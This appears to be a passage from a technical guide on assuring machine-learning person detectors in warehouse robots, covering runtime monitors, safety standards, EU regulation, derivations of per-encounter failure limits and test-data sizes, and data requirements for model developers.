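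The monitor removes requirements from the model only for the dangers it checks for. This monitor does not check for the worker at the shelf who is about to step out, so the slowing rule remains a requirement on the detector. Hawkins and colleagues say that choosing the bounds is one of the biggest difficulties with runtime monitors, and they tell engineers to base the bounds on the safe operating concept and the hazardous scenarios. The monitor should be independent of the components it checks, although it may use the same inputs.

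Bloomfield and colleagues divide the checks among three kinds of guard:

- An **environment guard** checks that conditions suit the model. A light meter could trigger the reduced operating domain for dim aisles.
- A **health guard** checks the model itself, for instance by altering an image slightly and seeing whether the detector changes its answer.
- A **behaviour guard** checks that inputs and outputs stay within known limits, as the speed rule does.

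A health guard cannot replace an environment guard, because a model may give the same wrong answer to every slightly altered version of an unfamiliar image. Some models also produce confidence values, but these are not probabilities, so the team has to find a safe threshold by testing and recalibrate it whenever the model changes. Guards that trigger too easily can be dangerous too, for example by stopping the robot repeatedly in front of an exit.

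### Safe-ROS: a monitor traced from hazard to test

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) presents a monitor built for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that carries messages between a robot's programs. In Safe-ROS, one subsystem handles normal operation and a separate safety system monitors it. The first subsystem may contain neural networks, but the demonstration used standard navigation software based on probabilistic methods.

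The team traced one requirement all the way from the hazard analysis to tests on a robot:

1. The original requirement was that the robot "shall maintain a safe distance from obstacles".
2. The team made this specific: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately.
3. FRET, the tool from the robot-assisted dressing study, translated the requirement into G(too_close → F stopped), which means that whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops.
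4. The team wrote the safety function as a small program with a single rule. A model checker explored all its possible runs and confirmed that whenever the program believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped.
5. Another program passes speed commands to the motors, or replaces them with zero after a stop request. The team proved this for a model of the program written in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs. The program on the robot is in Python.
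6. In the laboratory, the team moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time.

This is a good example of traceability, but it also shows how much of its meaning a requirement can lose while every link stays in place. "Immediately" became "eventually" because the model checker cannot handle explicit time limits. The safety program adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it has sent the stop command, so the proof would still hold if the brakes failed. The distance of 5 centimetres is safe only for a slow robot. Even with no delay, the warehouse robot could brake to a stop within it only from about 0.45 metres per second or less.

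The prototype's two subsystems also share a chassis, a computer and a laser sensor. Both use the same flattened version of the sensor's readings, so if that version omits an obstacle, the navigation software may drive the robot towards it and the monitor won't detect the danger. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should have separate hardware and redundant sensors.

They also say they have not formally established how the safety of the whole robot follows from the interaction between the two subsystems. Their proofs leave out perception errors, message delays and uncertainty in the motors and brakes. Stopping doesn't always make the robot safe, since it may stop beside a hazard. They acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the present monitor's job. The method would be more useful for responses that a cut-off can't provide, such as returning to a door.

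### What the functional-safety standards allow

For a mobile robot with an arm, the team would also have to consult ISO 10218, the industrial-robot standard revised in 2025. It ties safety functions to the performance levels of ISO 13849 or the equivalent integrity levels. Neither scale exempts a function that contains a trained model, and the difficulty is in showing that the model reaches the required level.

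ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers a way to classify the problem. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. One of its two scales describes how the system uses AI. The examples here are from the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | The detector slows the robot when someone is near |
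| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model checks the camera for dirt and reports a fault |
| B1 and B2 | Only during development; automated decisions are possible in the resulting function at B1 but not at B2 | A tool helps engineers design the scanner's stop function |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The detector picks quieter aisles, so the scanner has to stop the robot less often |
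| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated to have no effect on it | A model on another computer counts stock |

The other scale has three technology classes. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI using existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can give the system the properties it needs. In Class III, nobody has identified suitable methods. A trained image detector at level A1 would probably be in Class II at best, so the team would have to justify its additional methods to an assessor. ISO/IEC note that some standards explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems.

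A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to go further. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for part 1 from the German standards body DIN, says that part 1 will contain requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional functions that protect people from AI-controlled systems, and for AI as a development tool. Part 2 will give guidance and part 3 examples. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was last listed as a committee draft, and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026. A team designing a robot in late 2026 can use the drafts to prepare but can't yet claim conformity with a finished specification. Road vehicles have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

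### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers. An independent body must assess the products covered by Annex I, which include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The regulation also covers software that acts as a safety component, according to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedted Tech Regulatory Changes*, so detection software sold without a camera can fall under it.

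A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly has self-evolving behaviour. The wording is less clear about a detector that developers train once and then freeze, so a manufacturer should settle the question with an assessment body before relying on its own assessment.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added a second set of obligations. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment published on 24 July 2026, leaves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation alone, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them to that regulation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers must assess risks against current technical standards and, to limit their liability, consider the state of science and technology.

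The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus* (2026), welcomed the change because it ends double assessment, and estimated that it would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that it leaves workers' protections unsettled for two years. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category.

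Allocation affects whether a detector counts as a safety component. A detector that only improves efficiency does not, so manufacturers have a reason to describe theirs that way even when the robot's speed depends on it. An assessor can apply the same test as the designers by assuming the worst possible output from the detector and checking whether anyone could get hurt.

### What manufacturers have certified

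Announcements about "certified" AI safety products often fail to distinguish between the sensor, the model and the whole robot. The clearest example of certified learned person detection is for industrial machinery rather than a mobile robot. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its AI camera sensor, which stops a machine when it detects a person in a critical zone, had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508. SIL 1 is below the performance level d required for a driverless truck's person detection.

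Other products come closer to the warehouse robot, but their certificates don't establish that a learned person detector can protect people:

- **Sonair's ADAR One** is an ultrasonic sensor certified for detecting people and objects in SIL 2 and level d applications. All About Industries describes it as a safety layer beneath any camera or AI system.
- **Sick's safeVisionary2** is a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports that it has level c certification and can monitor a three-dimensional zone around a mobile robot.
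- **Mantis Robotics' MR-1** is a certified industrial robot that works without fences. The company markets it as "Physical AI", but in Rocking Robots' *Safety certification for fenceless high speed industrial robot* its chief executive credits proximity detection. That does not show that anyone certified a learned model.

Sick also sells a camera that uses AI to classify people around mobile machines. All About Industries' *Machine Safety Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* describes it as giving selective warnings. The driver is still responsible for stopping after a warning, so warnings are much easier to allocate to a model than automatic braking.

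Even with a suitable sensor certificate, the team has to assess the rest of the chain down to the brakes and check what the sensor detects as a person. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, a standard for sensors that protect people, notes that sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands.

### Should a model carry a safety function at all?

Bloomfield and colleagues allow a learned sensor in their example but keep machine learning out of the guards that check it. The guards need more assurance than the sensor, and a learned guard might be impossible to verify. The same argument applies to the warehouse robot's emergency stop. A scanner can do the job without recognising people, so giving that job to a learned model would make the stop hard to verify for little benefit.

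The case for learned detection starts with the restrictions that conventional protection places on autonomous machines, such as limiting a robot to 1 metre per second because its scanner can't tell people from shelves. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that these restrictions are often excessive, although they accept that AI has technical and legal obstacles of its own. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that aims to outperform light barriers by detecting people with cameras and AI. Learned detection may also improve safety where a conventional sensor cannot perceive the danger, such as a hand above the scanning plane or a worker about to step away from a shelf.

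The objection to using a model is therefore convincing when a conventional sensor can detect the hazard and the speed limit is tolerable. If no conventional sensor can detect it, leaving out the model leaves the hazard without protection, and the team has to decide whether it can gather enough evidence for the model or should restrict the robot instead.

For the warehouse robot, the scanner should be responsible for stopping. The detector can take on the slowing rule once the team has shown that it misses no more than one in 100,000 of the people who step out from the shelves. Until then, the robot should stay at 1 metre per second in the aisles.

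## Turning a safety target into numbers for a model

To build a detector that meets a safety target, a developer needs to know how far away it must detect a person and how often it may miss one. The distance is simple to calculate from the robot's speed and braking. The permitted failure rate is much easier to get wrong, because developers score a detector on individual images, but whether someone gets hurt depends on how it performs over a whole encounter.

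These calculations use a heavier version of the warehouse robot, with the camera as its only protection. It drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, and its brakes slow it at 1 metre per second squared. The brakes take hold half a second after the image that confirms a person. All these values are illustrative.

### How far away the robot must find a person

The robot has to stop before it meets a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second.

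| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, before the brakes take hold | 1.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The robot, while braking | 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) | 1.13 |
| The person, during the delay and 1.5 seconds of braking | 1.6 × 2.0 | 3.20 |
| Error in the person's estimated position | | 0.30 |
| Total | | 5.38 |

The robot must therefore confirm the person by the time they are about 5.4 metres away. More than half of that distance allows for the person's own walking, so 2.2 metres would be enough for someone standing still.

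The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards such as scanners and light curtains. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the 2024 edition's formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. K is the approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking, and T is the whole system's response time. D_DS allows for how far a body part can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z covers supplemental distances. When T is 2 seconds, K × T is the 3.2 metres in the table. The robot's own travel must be added to this, and the 2024 edition adds a calculation for mobile machines. The earlier calculations for this robot assumed a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. Using 1.6 instead raises the clearance the robot needs when it travels at 1 metre per second from 2.25 to 2.35 metres.

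ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. A worker running at 3 metres per second would raise the required distance to about 8.2 metres, so the recorded assumptions should include that nobody runs in the aisles.

Suppose the detector starts to find people reliably at 8 metres. The gap closes by 31 centimetres between images, so the detector has eight images in which to find the person before the gap shrinks to 5.4 metres.

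### From a rate per hour to a limit per encounter

Machine-safety standards set limits per hour, but this detector can only endanger someone when a person is there to miss. The conversion is

dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability that an encounter fails.

At performance level d, the earlier rate of ten encounters an hour gave a limit of one failed encounter in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. In a warehouse with forty encounters an hour, the limit falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the same detector could be acceptable in one building and not in another. Somebody has to count the encounters, but the count can come from outside the detector's test data. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) suggests taking the number of obstacles per stretch of road from public data for the area where the car will drive.

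*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) splits a limit on crashes further, by kind of dangerous situation. For each kind, it multiplies the probabilities that the situation arises, that perception fails in it in a dangerous way, and that this failure leads to a crash. It adds up the results, plus an allowance for unlisted situations, and treats the total as a risk budget. For the warehouse robot, straight aisles, blind corners and reversing would each get a share of the budget, so the limit for straight aisles would be stricter than 10⁻⁷.

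The team may want to claim that many people step aside, so only some failures end in a collision. Salay and colleagues allow an estimate of that share, but also suggest cautiously assuming that every such failure causes a collision. The cautious assumption is right here, because people's ability to avoid the harm was already a factor in the chart that produced level d. Counting it again would relax the limit twice for the same reason.

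### From single images to a whole encounter

The robot's tracker requires more than one detection before it triggers a stop, so that a single false detection does not halt the robot. Suppose it confirms a person after three detections in the eight images. An encounter then fails if the detector misses the person in six or more of them.

If the detector misses a person in any one image with probability *p*, and each miss is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly *k* misses in *n* images:

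P(k misses) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways *k* misses can be spread over *n* images. With p = 0.1, the probabilities of six, seven and eight misses add up to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one failed encounter in 43,000.

That is more than 200 times the limit of 10⁻⁷. According to the formula, though, the team could close the gap by reducing the miss probability per image from 0.1 to 0.039, which means raising recall from 0.90 to about 0.96. Such a large safety gain from a modest improvement in recall is suspicious, and it depends entirely on the assumption of independence.

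Successive images of the same person are rarely independent, because someone kneeling in a dark jacket will usually still be doing so a tenth of a second later. A beta-binomial model can represent this by drawing a separate miss probability for each encounter from a beta distribution, so that some people are easy to detect and others hard. In the table, the average miss probability stays at 0.1 and only the correlation between images of the same encounter changes.

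| Correlation | Chance of missing the next image after a miss | Probability that the encounter fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 1 | 0.1 |

Recall is 0.90 in every row, but the failure probability varies by a factor of more than 4,000. Even a correlation of 0.05, which a developer could easily overlook, makes encounters fail almost 30 times as often.

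The correlation between misses also determines how much slowing down reduces the failure probability. At 1 metre per second the robot needs 3.7 metres to stop, so the detector gets 16 images instead of eight. If the tracker still needs three detections, the failure probability falls about 24-million-fold when misses are independent, about ninefold when their correlation is 0.2, and not at all when they are fully correlated. A slower robot also hits less hard.

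The team can estimate the correlation from recorded encounters by checking how often a miss follows a miss. But the correlation and the average miss rate don't fully determine how many encounters fail. Suppose the detector never finds about 2% of people and misses the rest independently, with the average miss rate still 0.1 and the correlation still 0.2. Then about 2.2% of encounters fail, twice as many as in the beta-binomial model. Counting failed encounters directly is safer wherever there are enough recordings.

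Detector misses are likely to be correlated in practice. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car in a public driving dataset that a laser-based detector lost for three time steps, probably because the car was distant and black. They calculated the probability that a tracker should then assign to the car still being there, if that probability was 99.9% before the misses. Assuming independent misses, at 5% each, gives only 11%, while allowing for persistent misses gives 87.5%. So besides making the safety calculation wrong, a mistaken independence assumption can make the robot's tracker drop a person who is still there.

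Whether misses persist depends on their cause. In Salay and colleagues' example, a car waiting to turn left misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain or snow causes the errors, it may be reasonable to treat them as independent from one image to the next. If the oncoming car's paint reflects light badly, the problem recurs in every image. Salay and colleagues therefore use a separate formula for each condition to relate errors in single images to a dangerous sequence of errors.

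Some false alarms also repeat across images. A coat on a hook looks much the same in all eight images, so requiring three detections filters out random false detections but not repeated false detections of the coat.

### An aircraft braking alert, worked through

Ganesh Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* applies the same kind of derivation to an aircraft system that uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing and alerts the crew before they enter a prohibited area. The crew are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the alert is a backup, and safety engineers rate its loss as minor.

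The aircraft's distance calculation has the same form as the robot's. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second squared, so stopping takes about 66 metres. The detector must find the sign from 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. That is enough time for twelve images at roughly ten a second.

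The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two such signs, so the limit is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. This is 2,000 times looser than the robot's limit per encounter.

Ordinary code processes the detector's output and confirms a sign once at least six of the 12 images contain a detection, so the alert fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. Using the binomial formula, Pai finds that the alert just meets the target when the miss probability per image is about 0.124, and sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the alert fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows.

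Requiring six detections is a compromise. The permitted miss probability would rise to about 0.17 with five, but wrong confirmations would become more likely, and it would fall to about 0.08 with seven. Pai leaves out false alarms by assuming that nothing else in view resembles the sign, and accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

The paper ends up with ten requirements, including these:

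| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole learned component | Fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations |
| Code after the detector | Confirm a sign after at least six detections in 12 images |
| Model, per image | Miss the sign with a probability of at most 0.1 |
| Model, in testing | Achieve a recall of at least 0.9 |
| Model, per set of 12 images | Miss at most 18.7% of the images |

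Pai calculates the last limit as the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, which comes to just over two images in 12. A detector that misses each image independently with the permitted probability of 0.1 would exceed this limit in one approach out of nine. The limit can therefore serve as a warning sign during testing, but not as a pass mark for every approach.

### Is it harmless to assume independence?

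Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are not independent, since each shows almost the same scene as the one before and the network always gives the same answer to the same input. Pai argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which meet the target "by construction", and that whoever verifies the system must use realistic, correlated images. Pai adds that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so requirements derived from random errors describe the tolerable worst case.

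As a counterexample, suppose one sign in ten has faded, and the detector misses faded signs in all 12 images but finds every other sign in every image.

| Requirement | Limit | This detector |
|---|---|---|
| Miss probability per image | At most 0.1 | 0.1 (meets it) |
| Recall in testing | At least 0.9 | 0.9 (meets it) |
| Unconfirmed signs per taxi operation | Below 0.0002 | 0.1 (exceeds it 500-fold) |

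The per-image requirement is therefore guaranteed to meet the target only if the misses are independent. Random errors fall between the best and worst cases, so a limit calculated for them does not protect against worse patterns of misses. Misses can also be distributed more favourably than at random. *Self-driving car safety quantification* notes that the ideal pattern would spread out the correct detections so that none falls on an approach that already has one.

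The worst case is worse than full correlation. With an average of 1.2 misses per 12 images, as many as 17% of approaches could fail, if each failed approach had exactly seven misses and the others had none. Guaranteeing the target for any pattern of misses would require a miss probability per image of about 0.00012 instead of 0.1. Few developers could show that, so most teams will need evidence about how misses cluster.

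Pai would reply to the counterexample that the requirement on the whole component is still on the list. A tester who runs the component on realistic image sequences and counts unconfirmed signs will catch the faded ones. This reply is correct and makes the method usable, but it means the assurance comes from the per-encounter test, with the per-image limit as a useful guide during development.

The assumption is therefore harmless only if the people who build and test the model receive the per-encounter requirement. A supplier who receives only the recall figure can deliver this detector and pass every test. The team should send both requirements, and apply the per-image limit separately to each known condition that lasts for a whole encounter, such as a faded sign or a kneeling worker. The detector in the counterexample would fail on a test set of faded signs.

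### How much test data it takes

A measured miss probability is only an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to be from the true value:

P(|true value − measured value| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Here η is the number of independent samples and ε is the error the team will tolerate. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the error is larger. Solving for η gives at least 26,393 samples, and halving ε would quadruple that number. The inequality works for any distribution of inputs, as long as the samples are independent and represent the conditions of use. Because it is so general, it tends to overestimate the number of samples needed, and Pai notes that other methods may need fewer.

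Consecutive video images aren't independent samples. If the 26,393 images came from about 2,200 approaches, 12 from each, and the detector either succeeded on all the images from an approach or failed on all of them, they would provide only about 2,200 independent samples. The tolerated error would grow to about 0.042. A detector with a measured miss probability of 0.1 might then have a true miss probability of 0.14, well over the limit.

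For the per-encounter requirement, the team can use a simpler rule. If *n* independent encounters produce no failure, the true failure probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

| Limit per encounter | Encounters needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (aircraft alert) | About 15,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ (robot's detector, with a scanner to stop the robot) | About 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ (robot's detector alone) | About 30 million |

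At ten encounters an hour, 30 million encounters take 3 million hours. A hundred robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would need six years, and a single failure would extend the test by more than half. The limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to people who step out from the shelves. If the team staged one such encounter a minute, it could complete the 300,000 it needs in 5,000 hours, although encounters with the same few colleagues would not be independent either. Adding the scanner may therefore be what makes the requirement testable.

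Public datasets are far too small to test such limits. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested laser-based car detectors on two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They measured wrong detections instead of misses, but the statistics are the same. Their strictest limits were 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and their loosest allowed at most 1% of accepted detections to be wrong. Testing even the loosest limit takes 368 independent units with no errors. Their test sets held thousands of frames, but these came from only 67 recorded scenes in nuScenes and about 21 drives in KITTI.

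When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, 168 of their 240 tests were conclusive. The frames are dependent, so the correct count is of recordings, and with that count only five tests were conclusive, none of them at a target limit. Assessors should therefore ask how many separate people, places and days a large sample in a safety case contains.

### How operational profiles enter

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make it part of the definition of reliability. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

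λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where λᵢ is the probability that the model errs on an input from cell *i*, and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input comes from that cell. The same model can therefore have different failure probabilities in different places, as in this hypothetical case.

| People encountered | Failed encounters | Share in the test data | Share in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
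| Standing or walking | 1 in a million | 98% | 80% |
| Kneeling or lying | 100 in a million | 2% | 20% |
| Weighted total | | 3 in a million | 21 in a million |

The detector meets a limit of ten in a million on the test data but exceeds it in the warehouse, even though it behaves identically in both.

In a small artificial example, Dong and colleagues found an error probability of 0.0030 when they gave every cell equal weight and 0.0049 when they used the profile. The model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between two classes, where most inputs also fell. They then applied the method to images from a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot.

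In the method they describe for setting the model's target, analysts look for hazards with guide words, link each hazard to its causes in a fault tree, and try different failure probabilities for the components until the total risk is tolerable. For the underwater vehicle, they proposed using the performance of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but found hardly any data on it.

Getting the profile right is the hard part. Dong and colleagues assume for simplicity that the collected data match real use, but acknowledge that they often don't, because developers deliberately collect balanced data so that the model learns rare cases. A team can correct for this by reweighting the data, and can update the profile from what the robots see in operation. This takes fairly little effort, because nobody has to label the images to estimate the profile. Dong and colleagues also treat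 successive inputs as independent in their error probability. For the warehouse robot, it would be better for each cell to represent a kind of encounter, as in the table above, than a kind of image.

A profile is also a forecast, and it may become inaccurate if the warehouse changes its shelving next year. Patel and Jung point out a way to depend on it less. If the detector meets the limit separately in every condition, it meets the limit for any mixture of them, provided that the data for each condition resemble what the robot will meet there. The detector would then have to meet the limit of ten in a million for kneeling workers alone. This requires more testing, since each condition needs its own sample.

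Their results also show why a team has to test each condition instead of relying on a general score. They chose a threshold for discarding uncertain detections in clear weather and then used it in rain. When they counted frames, the threshold often let through too many wrong detections, even at a limit of 10%. Yet in one such case AUROC, a common measure of how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections, rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. At the stricter 1% limit, the transferred thresholds that passed kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so a planner would not have received most of the cars the detector had found. A requirement that limits false alarms must therefore also limit misses, because otherwise a detector can pass by reporting almost nothing.

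### Why hazard-weighted metrics can reverse a ranking

Recall gives harmless and dangerous misses equal weight, so *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each error by the effort the vehicle would need to avoid a collision.

Two hypothetical detectors for the heavier robot show how this can change a decision. The test images contain 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are 5.4 to 8 metres away and in or near the robot's path, where a miss matters most.

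| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People missed in total | 100 | 300 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| People missed in the critical zone | 50 | 5 |
| Miss probability in the critical zone | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Detector A has higher overall recall, but detector B is ten times better in the critical zone. The zone's boundaries come from the distance calculation, so they move if the robot has weaker brakes or a higher speed, and this may change which detector ranks higher. The weight for people closer than 5.4 metres shouldn't be zero, because a detection too late to prevent a collision at full speed can still make it less severe.

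Researchers have proposed several such metrics. They differ in what they treat as dangerous:

- Salay and colleagues count only the errors that their safety argument has identified as hazardous, with a separate score for each hazard and condition. An assessor can trace each score back to a claim about crashes.
- *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) treats a position error as unsafe if the detector places the object too far away. If it places the object too close, the vehicle usually just stops early.
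- *EPSM* (2025) combines the detection of objects and lanes into one score between 0 and 1, in which the worse of the two results counts for more. The paper states that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

A single score makes models easy to compare, but like average recall, it can hide a bad result for a rare group. Scoring each hazard separately takes more work but is much more useful for setting requirements.

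The weights also reflect judgement, so a team should check whether a better score means fewer collisions. This requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle acts on the detector's output and its movement changes the next camera images. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports such a check. Its metric measures whether the predicted box fully covers the real object as seen from the vehicle. Combined with a standard detection score, this metric correlated strongly with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. Training that gave extra weight to safety-critical regions also reduced collisions in models that plan a route directly from sensor data.

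### Deriving the requirement from the robot's behaviour

A requirement can also be derived from closed-loop behaviour. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies Salay and colleagues' template to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and a calculation of the car's motion shows that five more lead to a crash. The dangerous event is therefore a run of 14 misses. Recall does not measure such runs, but developers can look for them directly in recorded sequences.

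Where chance plays a larger part, a team can model the whole loop. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the camera and network with a table, estimated from recorded data, of the probability of each network output in each state of the system. Combining the table with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion gives a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with known probabilities. A tool can then calculate the chance of reaching an error state. The method uses a separate table for each environmental condition, which captures some of the correlation between images, since a dark aisle stays dark for the whole encounter. Within one condition, however, the model still draws each output independently of the previous ones, so a kneeling worker would need a separate condition.

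Such a model calculates the risk from the detector's performance. To derive a requirement, the team tries several failure probabilities and keeps the largest that gives an acceptable risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) compares two perception failure probabilities and finds visibly more accidents at 10⁻³ than at 10⁻⁴.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared ways of choosing which parts of the camera image a detector should process, using the same detector throughout. The closed-loop experiments used 155 simulated routes with three runs each, and the scores were how often the car failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard for no reason. A method that tests how the planner would react to hypothetical objects had the best results on both. It braked hard without need significantly less often than every other perception method, and missed necessary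 braking significantly less often than two of them. The detector's recall would not have predicted these differences, since the detector never changed.

For the warehouse robot, the equivalent scores would be missed stops and needless stops per thousand encounters. These scores include effects that the binomial formula leaves out, such as the extra images the detector gets once the robot starts to slow. But the simulated camera has to resemble the real one. The *Check Your Blind Spots* experiments had to run the simulator without two components trained on real images, so the tested software differed slightly from the software that would drive the car. The warehouse team should expect similar compromises and repeat a sample of the simulated encounters with the real robot and a dummy before relying on the numbers.

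## Writing requirements that a model developer can build and test to

The warehouse team now requires its learned component to confirm each person by the time they are 5.4 metres away, and to fail in fewer than one encounter in ten million. The model's developers can't work from that alone, because they handle labelled images rather than encounters. They need to know what to measure on each image, in which conditions, and what images to collect.

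### From the component to the model

This translation is the second stage of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues call for at least two kinds of requirement on the model. Performance requirements set a measurable threshold, such as a recall or a position error. Robustness requirements list the conditions in which the model must still meet that threshold. Both should concern only outputs that matter for safety, since a general score counts all mistakes equally, even though misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

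In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it "in their correct position". For the model, this becomes an accuracy of at least 0.93 in detecting whether anyone is there, and a position within 5 pixels of the true one. Under the robustness requirements, the model must achieve this in all the lighting the car will encounter and whatever the person's pose.

Whether 5 pixels is close enough depends on the camera. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera is 0.3 metres above the floor, and the software estimates a person's distance from how far below the horizon their feet appear:

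distance = 640 × camera height ÷ pixels below the horizon

where 640 describes the lens. The feet of someone 5.4 metres away appear about 36 pixels below the horizon. If the detector places them 5 pixels too high, the software puts the person at 6.3 metres. The error is almost 0.9 metres, and the stopping calculation allowed only 0.3. The team would have to require an error of less than 2 pixels, or mount the camera a metre above the floor, where 5 pixels would be acceptable.

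Hawkins and colleagues suggest validating the model's requirements through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. The simulated detector should make the worst errors the requirements permit, because a more accurate detector would hide gaps in the requirements.

Some requirements can't be tested on the model alone. Whether a model meets a time limit depends on the computer that runs it, and compressing the model to fit that computer can lower its scores. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification tests on the deployment hardware.

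### Four properties of the data

The third stage of AMLAS turns the model's requirements into data requirements, which cover four properties.

| Property | Meaning | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the data match the operating domain and the machine | Every image shall come from the robot's type of camera, mounted 0.3 metres above the floor. |
| Completeness | How fully the data cover the listed variations in conditions | The images shall show people standing, walking, kneeling and lying down, at each of three light levels from 100 lux upwards. |
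| Accuracy | How correctly the data and labels record what was there | The bottom of each box shall be within 1 pixel of where the person touches the floor. |
| Balance | How the samples are spread over classes and other important groups | At least a quarter of the people in the training images shall be kneeling or lying down. |

Accuracy here refers to the data, not the model's score. The example allows an error of 1 pixel because labels that were 5 pixels off could not show whether a detector was accurate to within 2 pixels. Labelling rules must also specify in advance how to label doubtful cases. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled retinal images. When the specialists settled disagreements by adjudication instead of a majority vote, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

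A dataset can be balanced between classes but imbalanced within them. In the data DeepMind used to train a model for predicting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men, although doctors would use the model for women too.

Developers need three separate datasets. They train and tune the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. People outside the development team then check the chosen model on verification data. Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to contain many difficult but realistic cases, so it need not be balanced. The miss rate on this data therefore doesn't estimate the miss rate in use unless someone reweights the cases to match how often they occur in use.

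Someone must also explain why data with these properties should produce a model that meets its requirements. AMLAS calls for this explanation in writing, but Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective.

### The stop-sign case

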